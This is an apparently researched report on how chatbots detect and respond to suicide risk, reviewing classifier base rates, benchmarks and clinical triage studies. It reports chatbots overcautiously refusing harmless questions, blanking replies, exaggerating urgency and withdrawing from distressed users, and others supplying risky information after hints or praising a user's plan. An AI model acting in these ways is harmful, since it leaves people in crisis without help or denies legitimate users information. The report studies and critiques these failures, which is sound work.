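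But about one in 180 of Cerebral's messages was a crisis, compared with one in 2,000 at ChatGPT's base rate. At ChatGPT's rate, only about 15% of the same system's alarms would be correct, and there would be too many for people to read. A general-purpose chatbot usually has to act on an alarm automatically, so the harm from a false alarm depends on what the chatbot does. Showing an unnecessary banner does very little harm. Anthropic deliberately has its classifier show one for fictional scenarios about suicide as well as for possible suicidal thoughts, so a novelist may see a helpline number they do not need. Blocking the reply does more harm to a user who is not in danger, and may do even more to one who is.

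Developers can partly avoid the trade-off by using two detectors in sequence. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, does this. A fast classifier flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If the model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

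Suppose, for example, that the first detector has the figures in the top row of the table, and that the second confirms 95% of the real cases it receives and dismisses 98% of the false alarms. Together they would catch about 465 of the 500 risky messages and raise about 600 false alarms, so 44% of alarms would be correct. However, the second detector can't catch risky messages that the first one misses, because it never receives them.

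Among 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians found three mentions of self-harm that brought up no crisis resources, and no such failures for suicide risk. But they read only the conversations that a separate language model had flagged and Ash's classifier had not, so a hint that both systems missed would have counted as harmless. Four of the study's six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

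OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

### When the training mixture differs from real life

Because risky messages are rare, developers often train a classifier on a much higher proportion of them than it will receive in use. The classifier then learns a base rate that is too high.

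Suppose half of the training messages show risk and the classifier gives a new message a score of 0.9. Nine in ten training messages with that score would be risky, so the odds are 9 to 1. Without the wording, the odds would be even, so the wording multiplies them by nine. In real use, where one message in 2,000 shows risk, the odds start at 1 to 1,999. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 1,999, or a probability of about 0.45%. A message would need a score of 0.9995 to have a 50% chance of being risky.

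Anyone who knows the true base rate can correct for this with the same arithmetic. A developer who doesn't make the correction, and treats a score of 0.9 as near certainty, will get many false alarms and may then raise the threshold so high that the detector misses hints and milder disclosures.

Cerebral's classifier shows the effect on a smaller scale. Crises made up about a third of its training messages but only 5.4% of those the keyword list passed to it in use. As a result, it estimated the odds of a crisis at roughly four times their real value. Swaminathan and colleagues accepted this because it added false alarms rather than misses.

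The kind of harmless message matters as much as the number. To gather enough crisis examples, the team had labelled messages that patients wrote in the week before a known crisis. Many of the harmless messages in the collection therefore came from people who were already struggling, and in an early test on them the classifier's specificity was only 0.12. In real use, where most messages were routine, such as thanks for arranging an appointment, its specificity was 0.97. A detector whose harmless examples come from unrelated forums, such as the one on geopolitics, will probably do worse in real use than in testing, because its training data contains few examples that help distinguish despair from an ordinary bad week.

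### Common topics and rare ones

A classifier can also learn to associate risk too closely with the topics that people in its training data happened to write about. Suppose that 1,000 training posts mention depression and 900 of them are labeled "risk", while only four posts in the whole set mention debt. The classifier can then do well in training by relying on the word "depression". Afterwards it may give a high risk score to "my depression has been so much better since the spring" and a low one to "the bank's last letter came today, after friday it's nobody's problem".

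Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, summarise earlier research, much of it their own, which found that classifiers can rely too heavily on common topics and respond too weakly to rare ones. Depression, anxiety, relationship problems and hopelessness appear so often in posts labelled as suicidal that a classifier may treat them as sufficient evidence and ignore the context. Immigration, racism and financial crisis appear rarely, so it may barely react to them. People whose despair has a less common cause are therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

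Their new study examined two classifiers, one trained on the Maryland Reddit posts and the other on some of those posts plus artificial ones written to cover the missing topics. For each topic, they averaged the classifier's internal numbers over posts about it, did the same for unrelated posts, and measured the angle between the two averages. A wider angle means that the classifier represents the topic more distinctly. Immigration, family issues and financial crisis became more distinct after the artificial posts were added. That fits the theory that the classifier had been trained on too few examples, but the angle doesn't measure whether the classifier misses fewer messages.

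### Two detectors that misfired

Two tests in 2026 examined safeguards in systems already available to users. In both, the safeguards often failed to match the danger the person described.

The first involved a filter that left people with no reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on simulated crisis conversations. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The evidence suggests that a filter, rather than a technical fault, caused this. The affected replies carried a content-filter flag, and they arrived in about 3 seconds, compared with 17 for real answers. In 46 conversations, the final reply was blank on all three runs and the blanks fell in exactly the same places, although the model's wording otherwise varied between runs.

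The filter blocked 34.2% of attempted replies in conversations that followed an "escalation pattern" (39 of 114) and 13% in those involving psychosis, but only 0.8% in conversations about suicide planning and preparation (1 of 120). Rein and colleagues conclude that it reacts to agitation and hostility instead of danger. If they are right, someone who is frightened and angry may get no reply when they most need a calm one.

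The contrast is probably real, but less clear than it looks. The 114 attempts were 38 conversations run three times each, so the 34.2% rests on the equivalent of about 13 conversations. The benchmark also labels each conversation by the stage the person has reached. By that measure, the filter silenced 17.8% of attempts at the planning stage and only 2.4% at the ideation stage, so it affected some people who had a plan. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people who use Claude's own app may never encounter it. The next version, Fable 5.1, went silent in only 1.7% of attempts.

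The second failure was an inconsistent crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the launch, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, each in one version with medical findings such as laboratory results and one without. They ran each of the 14 versions 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared for only four versions, and never appeared in the 160 runs of the other ten.

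One scenario described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 attempts without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer. Perhaps the extra medical text diluted the warning signs, much as "lol" lowers a score, but the researchers could not see inside the detector to check. The banner was also less reliable when the person had thought of a method, which is a higher level on the Columbia scale, and appeared for one of the six vignettes of that kind.

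For the 27-year-old, the written reply that accompanied the banner also appeared without it. In every attempt, with or without the laboratory results, the reply advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, including the 16 attempts in which the detector did not trigger and the crisis line did not appear. The physicians who set the standard for the test considered that advice acceptable.

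## Indirect and moderate warning signs that chatbots misjudge

Chatbots respond best at the extremes of suicide risk. They usually show concern when someone announces a plan and answer when a student asks about national suicide statistics. They make most of their mistakes in between, when a person only hints at danger or describes suicidal thoughts that are worrying but not an emergency.

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers that tested how chatbots reply to people who disclose a risk of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots of every kind generally did well on empathy, validation and support, but they did not ask about risk unprompted. They did worst when the disclosure was ambiguous or moderate, often failing to recognise implicit risk or to direct the person to human help. Leading commercial models such as ChatGPT and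 Claude gave better replies than openly available models and many companion apps. The search ended in December 2025, so the review excludes tests published later.

In recent tests, chatbots have tended to underreact to ambiguous messages and overreact to moderate ones. An ambiguous message might be "Does life insurance still pay out if I only took it out last year?" The person asking may be in acute danger or just filling in a form. A moderate one might be "I sometimes think everyone would be fine without me, but I wouldn't do anything." This person's thoughts are fairly clear, but it is hard to judge how soon they need help.

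### Questions of intermediate risk

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, is the best-known test of the middle range. Petrova (2025) describes the method in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The team wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from statistics to requests for advice to lethality. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question from 1 to 5, and their average rating placed it at one of five risk levels, from very low to very high. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. They recorded whether each of the 9,000 answers was direct, meaning it gave specific information related to the question, or indirect, meaning it deflected, generalised or refused.

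The chatbots mostly responded sensibly to questions at the highest and lowest risk levels. None directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, but Gemini answered only 25% of the time and withheld harmless statistics.

Between the extremes of very low and very high risk, whether a chatbot answered directly had little to do with the clinicians' risk ratings. ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Claude answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. Elbarbary and colleagues report that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions were not statistically different from those for very-low-risk ones. But the study had only 30 questions, and asking each one 100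 times doesn't make up for that, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Much the same team repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the 30 questions to five chatbots and collected 30,000 answers. Half came from the ordinary web apps and half through application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that other companies use to build products on a model. The table shows how often the web apps gave a direct answer.

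| Web app | Very low risk | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100% | 100% | 74% | 41% | 6% |
| Claude | 100% | 100% | 86% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini | over 99% | 100% | 89% | 85% | 14% |
| Grok | 97% | 91% | 48% | 18% | 3% |
| Llama | 99% | over 99% | 58% | 38% | under 1% |

In a clear change from the earlier results, the apps now answer less often as the risk rises. ChatGPT's app also answered every request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, though ChatGPT had often declined such requests in the first test.

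But the averages overstate how well the apps distinguish levels of risk. Four of the five high-risk questions have almost the same wording and differ mainly in the means of suicide they ask about. Claude's app answered three of them every time and never answered the fourth. ChatGPT's app answered one of them 97% of the time and the others between 18% and 30%. This looks more like a reaction to particular words than a judgment of risk, a possibility McBain's team had already raised about the first test.

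Products that other companies build on the same models may also be less cautious than the apps. Through the APIs, the five models gave direct answers to 80% of high-risk questions and 25% of very-high-risk ones, compared with 48% and 5% in the apps. Claude never answered a very-high-risk question in its app but did so 48% of the time through the API.

Both tests measured whether a chatbot answered, not how good or dangerous the answer was. The clinicians rated the risk that someone might use an answer to enable suicide, not the risk to the person asking. Two of the ten medium-risk questions are requests for advice for someone having suicidal thoughts. That person needs a direct answer, such as a crisis line and encouragement to contact someone. Grok's app gave no direct answer in 200 attempts at these two questions, while each of the other apps gave one at least 90% of the time. Grok's low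 rates in the table therefore partly reflect a failure to help.

### Hints that chatbots take literally

Few of those 30 questions reveal anything about the person asking. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested a message in which the user's situation is the warning sign. The user says they have just lost their job, then asks a factual question. Many people might ask it out of curiosity, but the answer could help someone who is planning suicide. A reply failed if it supplied the information.

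To get the best possible performance from the models, the researchers gave each one written instructions based on clinical guidelines, including a warning not to enable suicidal ideation. In many runs they also placed the message after part of a real therapy transcript. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model still supplied the information, although the smaller Llama models did not. In one reply, GPT-4o responded to the distress by saying it was sorry and suggesting contact with a mental health professional, but then answered the question anyway.

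Chatbots marketed for therapy also gave mixed results. Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, and a "Therapist" character on Character.AI supplied the information. Pi, Serena and a "Therapist" in OpenAI's GPT Store did not.

The job-loss message was one of ten in a wider test, which used two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal ideation, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive and compulsive behaviour. The language models failed about 20% of the time on suicidal ideation, and at least that often across all five symptoms. The therapy chatbots failed about half the time overall, and Noni about 60%. Sixteen human therapists failed 7% of the time.

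These rates are rough, especially for the therapy chatbots, which answered only ten messages each. Mentioning a job loss during an unrelated therapy session may also have confused the models. But the test was lenient in one respect, because a model could pass the job-loss question by withholding the information, even if it didn't ask whether the person was safe.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and more varied set of 2,046 messages, drawn at random from 12 public mental health datasets that include counselling transcripts, forum posts and artificial conversations. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis and "no crisis", and classed 380 as suicidal ideation. Five models answered every message three times with no special instructions. GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate),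 using criteria written by psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience of mental health problems.

Most of the replies were good. Of the 1,140 that each model gave to messages about suicidal ideation, about 4 from GPT-5 nano were graded harmful, compared with 11 from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73 from Grok 4 Fast. Messages about self-harm drew harmful replies more often: 1.9% of the time from DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.9% from GPT-4o mini, 4.8% from Llama 4 Scout and 17.5% from Grok 4 Fast. The differences between models suggest that developers can prevent most of these failures. The grades GPT-4o mini gave were within one point of the human experts' 84% of the time, so small differences between the better models may mean little.

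The models were generally reliable when people stated their distress outright. When someone only hinted at danger while asking for information, the models were more likely to give a neutral, technically accurate answer without checking on the person. Grok 4 Fast often gave a brief caution and then the information requested. This finding comes from reading the replies, not from a separate failure rate for hints, so it does not show how much more often the models fail to respond well to them.

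### Why a literal reading wins

The two halves of the job-loss message are a warning sign only when read together, and nothing in the wording prompts the chatbot to connect them. Losing a job is common, and the factual question has an undisputed answer, so a reply that only answers the question looks complete. To ask about the person's safety, the chatbot has to leave the question unanswered and bring up a subject the user never mentioned.

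A literal reading is also usually correct. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask the factual question is suicidal, and suicidal people are 20 times as likely as the others to mention a lost job alongside it. The odds that someone who mentions a lost job is suicidal are then 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. A chatbot that assumes these users just want the information would be right about 98% of the time. If nearly everyone who asked similar questions in a language model's training examples just wanted an answer, training will have made the model more likely to simply answer.

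As with a risk detector's threshold, though, the right choice also depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If ignoring a suicidal person does 100 times as much harm as asking an unnecessary question, the chatbot should ask whenever the probability that the person is suicidal is above about 1%. At 2%, it should ask even though the person is probably fine.

Post-training can strengthen a model's habit of taking messages literally. Moore and colleagues argue that developers design language models to be compliant, whereas a therapist sometimes has to challenge or redirect a client. People rating replies to ordinary factual questions will usually prefer the one that answers the question. If few of the rated messages call for a pause, training does little to teach the model when to pause.

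That would be a gap in the training data, but not necessarily a lack of knowledge about suicide. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models answered indirect questions neutrally despite being able to label them as signs of a crisis. When instructed to classify messages, GPT-4o mini agreed with four human experts somewhat better than they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.55. When it received a message with no instructions, it sometimes answered neutrally. The instruction to classify directs the model to the person's state, which is easy to overlook when answering an ordinary question.

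The kappa covers all kinds of crisis, including many plain disclosures, so it does not prove that the model recognises every hint. Still, at least some of these failures seem to happen because the model does not use an ability it already has. Training on more examples of suicidal messages would help with these failures only if it also taught the model to consider the person's safety without being told to.

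### Moderate risk and excessive urgency

Chatbots make the opposite mistake when a message contains all the relevant facts and they have to decide how urgent it is. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested this in March 2026 with 112 invented cases. The cases covered psychiatric problems from suicidality and depression to psychosis and eating disorders, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency:

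- routine, for self-care or an appointment already planned;
- intermediate, for an assessment within a week;
- urgent, for an assessment within 24 to 48 hours;
- emergency, for an immediate assessment.

A language model turned each case into a message, typically more than 500 words long, from the person affected or someone close to them. Each of the 15 chatbots received one message per case, along with definitions of the four levels, and had to choose a level.

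The 15 chatbots chose correctly in 94% of the emergencies but only 20% of the intermediate cases. Accuracy was 46% for routine cases and 52% for urgent ones. Nine chatbots did worse on the intermediate cases than guessing would have, and four got all 28 of those cases wrong.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 (97%) recommended care sooner than the case required. The other 23 classed emergencies as urgent, so no chatbot underestimated the urgency of a case below the emergency level. This bias toward caution makes the chatbots' accuracy on emergencies less impressive than it looks, because a chatbot that called every case an emergency would score 100% on those cases. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency the most.

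The researchers also removed the definitions and asked only for a one-sentence recommendation about what to do next. The chatbots handled 96% of the emergencies but only 30% of the intermediate cases correctly, so the wording of the task does not explain the pattern.

Clinicians also find intermediate cases hard. Fifty of them rated the same cases, with five to eight judging each one. Their overall agreement (kappa) was 0.50, and they agreed less on intermediate and urgent cases than on those at either end of the scale. Some of the chatbots' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion. But the chatbots were still least accurate at the intermediate level when the researchers counted only cases on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed.

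The chatbots were much better at ranking cases than at choosing a risk level for each one. Most put the cases in roughly the right order of urgency but set the cutoffs between levels too low. Adjusting each chatbot's cutoffs using one set of messages also improved its accuracy on newly worded messages about the same cases, and it caught as many emergencies as before. This suggests that much of the problem with moderate risk is correctable, although nobody has shown that the adjustment works on new cases.

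Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the excessive urgency comes either from training text full of stories about people getting worse or from later safety training, but they tested neither explanation. When the chatbots underrated the 23 emergencies, they often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly but chose a lower urgency level because the person expressed no active suicidal intent or lacked some other standard sign of an emergency. A chatbot can therefore rely too much on an explicit statement of intent even when it has all the other facts.

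Older chatbots were less consistently biased towards caution. In *Beyond human expertise* (2023), ChatGPT rated the risk of a suicide attempt much lower than mental health professionals did in all four versions of a case. It gave three versions the same score, and its rating of the most dangerous one fell at the 5th percentile of the professionals' ratings. *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023) found that GPT-4's estimates were close to those of professionals, while GPT-3.5's were still too low. Those models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

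A 2025 study of cases involving veterans, which Elbarbary and colleagues summarise, fits the pattern less easily. Taken together, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini did worst at the extremes, rating the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. GPT-4o still recommended hospital for every veteran, whatever the level of risk. Its recommendations were more cautious than its ratings, so a test of only one would have been misleading.

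### The harm of treating every hint as a crisis

A developer could make a chatbot miss fewer hints by having it treat every ambiguous message as an emergency, but in the job-loss example, 49 of every 50 people who received a crisis response would not have been suicidal. Some would be annoyed, and others might be upset about losing their job and find that the chatbot will no longer discuss it. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that excessive urgency makes health care less efficient and may reduce people's trust in the advice. Someone with passing thoughts of death who is told to go to hospital at once may decide not to mention those thoughts again.

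Refusing to discuss suicide can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Cantor and colleagues note that an indirect answer is not automatically safe, because it may leave someone without the resources they need. A worried friend, a bereaved parent or a person trying to understand their own feelings may ask about suicide for good reasons. In the first test of the 30 questions, Gemini was so cautious that it withheld even basic statistics.

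Stock replies are a milder version of the same problem. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini often told people who disclosed a crisis that it was sorry but could not provide the help they needed, and suggested they talk to a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation received middling grades, a much higher share than for the other models. The researchers worry that such replies may make people feel dismissed and discourage them from seeking help again.

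A chatbot can respond to a hint by asking about it, without ignoring it or declaring an emergency. After the job-loss message, it could say that losing a job can be very hard, ask whether the person has been having thoughts of suicide, and hold back the information until they reply. If someone is giving away a cat, it could ask what has changed before suggesting a new home, and a short answer might settle the matter. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots did not ask about risk unprompted, even though asking does the least harm if the suspicion is wrong.

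## Incomplete help after the risk is recognised

A chatbot can recognise the danger and reply kindly without giving a crisis line or asking whether the person has a plan or the means to carry it out. The warm tone can make such a reply look better than it is. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots rated possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. The chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating, even when experts on suicide judged them inappropriate.

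### A test that no chatbot passed

In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues tested 29 chatbots and judged none of them adequate. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 of the chatbots were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each one a series of messages modelled on the Columbia scale, beginning with "I feel very depressed" and ending with the user saying they were about to act.

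Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes how researchers checked whether each chatbot gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist, made its own limits clear, and responded consistently and responsibly. They rated a chatbot marginal if it fell short without seeming to increase the danger, and inadequate if it did worse. Fifteen were marginal and 14 were inadequate. In one exchange, the user hinted that they were about to act, and the chatbot praised their determination and asked to hear more about their plans.

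Wrong emergency numbers were the most common error, according to Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*. Of the 23 chatbots that advised emergency help, 18 first gave a number for another country, usually the United States. Even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the correct number.

The criteria for the top grade were probably too strict, so a fairly good reply could miss it. A chatbot that does not know where the user is can only guess which phone number to give or ask for the user's location. If an adequate reply had to include the right number from the start, that requirement alone ruled out at least 24 of the 29 chatbots. Pichowicz also thinks that a chatbot should tell someone in crisis "I cannot help you" and send them to professionals, which other researchers believe could do harm.

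The other results are harder to excuse. Six chatbots never advised emergency help, although the conversation ended with someone about to attempt suicide, and nearly half of the apps gave no correct number even when the user had named a country. The lowest grade, "inadequate", covers different kinds of failure. Only 15 chatbots were graded marginal, so at least eight of the 23 that advised emergency help must have been graded inadequate for another reason.

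### Outdated numbers

Chatbots may also give outdated crisis numbers. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, asked several early chatbots about suicide. Bard, Bing and ChatGPT 3.5 all gave a hotline number, but only Bing gave 988, the American crisis line since July 2022. The other two presumably gave the longer number that 988 replaced. That number still connects to the same service, so the error probably did little harm, but a closed line would not have connected the caller to anyone.

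Training data is a plausible cause of both kinds of error. A language model learns phone numbers from text, and that text probably mentions American crisis lines far more often than Polish ones. When a number changes, the old one probably also appears more often than the new one for some years. None of these researchers tested that explanation. Besides improving the training text, a developer can have the product look up the current number for the user's country.

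### How DistressBench scores a reply

A single grade cannot show which part of the help was missing. DistressBench, which Rein and colleagues developed at the company Scale AI, scores each part separately. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations, on subjects from grief and loneliness to suicide planning and the aftermath of an attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three messages in nearly all the others.

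Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, such as giving the number of a crisis line, and the checklists contain 6,901 criteria in total. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether a chatbot's last reply met each criterion.

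The score for a conversation is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

A checklist might have four criteria worth 50 points in total: giving a crisis line (20), recognising the suicidal thoughts (15), responding with compassion (10) and saying that the chatbot is not a clinician (5). A reply that meets every criterion except the crisis line scores 30 out of 50, or 60%. A reply that gives the crisis line and responds with compassion, but doesn't acknowledge the suicidal thoughts or say that the chatbot is not a clinician, also scores 60%. Different failures can therefore have the same score, and telling them apart requires the results for each criterion.

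Each of the 25 models answered every conversation three times, and its overall score is the average. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%, largely because its replies often showed no sign of recognising the crisis. Models scored lower on conversations with several messages than on single exchanges.

Complete replies were rare. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. The clinicians' sample replies scored 98.7%, so meeting nearly all the criteria is possible. But the clinicians had the checklist in front of them, so this is not a fair estimate of how well a person would do without it.

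The table shows how much of the weight models earned for each kind of criterion. The best figures come from more than one model.

| Kind of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Suggests nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
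| Offers steps to reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| States the chatbot's limits | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models do well at avoiding mistakes but worse at actively helping. The median model almost never lectures people or suggests anything harmful, but it earns less than half of the weight for de-escalation, such as leading a breathing exercise. Several models scored above 85% for compassion and below 50% for de-escalation. Replies did not become much more complete as the danger grew. The average score was 70.5% when the person was contemplating harm, 70.0% when they were planning it and 71.9% when they were acting on it.

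The lowest score, 8.3% for stating limits, is also the least important. The drafting model put this criterion in every checklist by default, and the clinicians gave it only about 5% of the total weight. Leaving it out would raise a model's overall score by at most 3.9 percentage points.

Length is a bigger complication, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model, and it drops from first place to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since a crisis line, a safety plan and a question about means all add words. But the scoring doesn't account for the fact that someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

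### The recognition-action gap

The recognition-action gap is the share of recognised crises in which a chatbot leaves out a step that clinicians specified. Rein and colleagues counted a crisis as recognised only if the reply met every criterion for identifying it, then checked whether the reply missed at least one criterion for crisis resources. The 25 models recognised the crisis in 36,337 attempts, about 68% of those that had both kinds of criteria. They missed at least one resource criterion in 12,824 of the recognised cases, a gap of 35.3%. The gap was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

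The gap covers about a third of the crises that chatbots recognised, but in most of these conversations the chatbot still suggested some form of human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 randomly chosen conversations from the gap. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot had at some point encouraged the person to contact a crisis line, an emergency service, a professional or someone they trusted. In 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route to human help, and 8% offered none that suited the level of risk. If the sample is typical, these are about 2% and 3% of all the crises that chatbots recognised. A language model did most of this classification, and a researcher checked 20 of the conversations, so the small percentages are approximate.

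Most of the gap therefore consists of help that was too general, such as advice to talk to a professional when the clinician wanted a specific crisis line. Some of it also comes from counting only the last reply. In 25 of the 120 sampled conversations with several messages, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it at the end. Rein and colleagues defend the rule because the last reply is the one the person is left with. But a user can scroll up, and a counsellor who repeated the number in every message would soon sound mechanical.

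The scoring method does not fully account for the gap. Clinicians who judged a smaller set of replies found a gap of 38.0%, compared with 38.6% when language models did the judging. Brevity does not explain the gap either, since it was nearly as large among the longest replies (33.7%) as among the shortest (36.5%). Models also usually preferred their own reply to one that included the missing step, so most of the gap does not seem to come from an inability to provide that step.

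DistressBench has the opposite bias to the Polish test. Its resource criteria assume that the user is in the United States, so a chatbot that gave everyone the 988 number would lose no points, even though the number would be useless to someone in Poland.

### Late referral

In ChatGPT's first year, one worry was that chatbots suggested human help too late. In *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression*, Heston (2023) tested 25 counselling chatbots that ran on ChatGPT 3.5 and were free on the website FlowGPT. Heston sent each chatbot a fixed series of increasingly serious messages, whatever it replied, and recorded when it first recommended a human counsellor and when it refused to continue without one.

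In one series, the user went through the nine items of a standard depression questionnaire and reported having each symptom nearly every day. On average, the chatbots first recommended talking to a human after about four messages and ended the conversation after about eight. Heston concluded that they delayed referral "to a perilous extent".

That conclusion is too harsh. A minority of chatbots that recommended a human very late raised the average, and at least half had done so by the second message. Most ended the conversation only at the ninth message, which was the first to mention thoughts of death or self-harm. The earlier messages covered symptoms such as poor sleep, low energy and loss of appetite, so a chatbot that stopped sooner would have been refusing to talk to people because they were depressed.

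The way the chatbots stopped is more worrying. Only two of the 25 gave a suicide hotline when they stopped, and 22 resumed the conversation if the user ignored the refusal and went back to milder messages. A counsellor would also keep talking to someone who changed the subject, but would return to the risk of suicide. The refusals were so alike that Heston thought they came from safeguards in ChatGPT itself rather than from the designers of the counselling chatbots. These systems are long obsolete, so the results are only of historical interest.

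### Access to means

At the end of Heston's other series of messages, the user disclosed that they had the means of suicide within reach, and the typical chatbot responded by ending the conversation. A better response would have been to give a crisis line and ask, "Is there someone who could look after that for you tonight?"

There is little evidence on whether current chatbots do this. In Campbell and colleagues' test, none of the three early chatbots addressed lethality, meaning how likely the person was to die if they acted. DistressBench's published results do not separate access to means from other steps. Zuromski and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, so probably few of the replies dealt with means.

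Zuromski and colleagues suggest that developers have made chatbots too cautious. A chatbot trained never to discuss methods of suicide may also avoid asking whether the person has access to one, even though the question gives the person no new information and the answer might change what the chatbot should say next.

### When a chatbot withdraws

A chatbot can also acknowledge the risk and then do less to keep the person talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past suicide attempt. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and labelled the model's reply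 before sending the next.

Nearly all of the 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But only 41% named a specific resource, such as a helpline, and 14% invited the client to say more about the problem. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure was the first message and 0.8% if it was the seventh. Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly.

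Judd and colleagues argue that this may feel like dismissal. People often tell a chatbot things they are afraid to tell anyone else, and if its replies then become less inviting, they may decide they should have kept quiet. This is a reasonable inference from research on stigma, but the study's participants only judged the replies, and it did not measure how real users would feel.

The study also tested only one model, and only one person labelled each reply. Each message added another risk factor, so the design cannot show whether the model withdrew because the risk was rising or because the conversation was getting longer. Testing equally long conversations about something harmless, such as moving house, would help settle this.

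Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, criticise chatbots that withdraw more abruptly, refusing to discuss a crisis beyond a standard referral to a hotline. They believe developers design chatbots this way to limit legal liability, though they give little direct evidence of this motive. Like Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, they worry that stock messages discourage people, such as teenagers opening up for the first time, from seeking help again.

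They would rather have chatbots imitate teachers, religious leaders and other lay people with crisis training like QPR. Such a helper keeps talking with the person before and during a referral and works out a next step the person is willing to take, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a crisis line. Several of the authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

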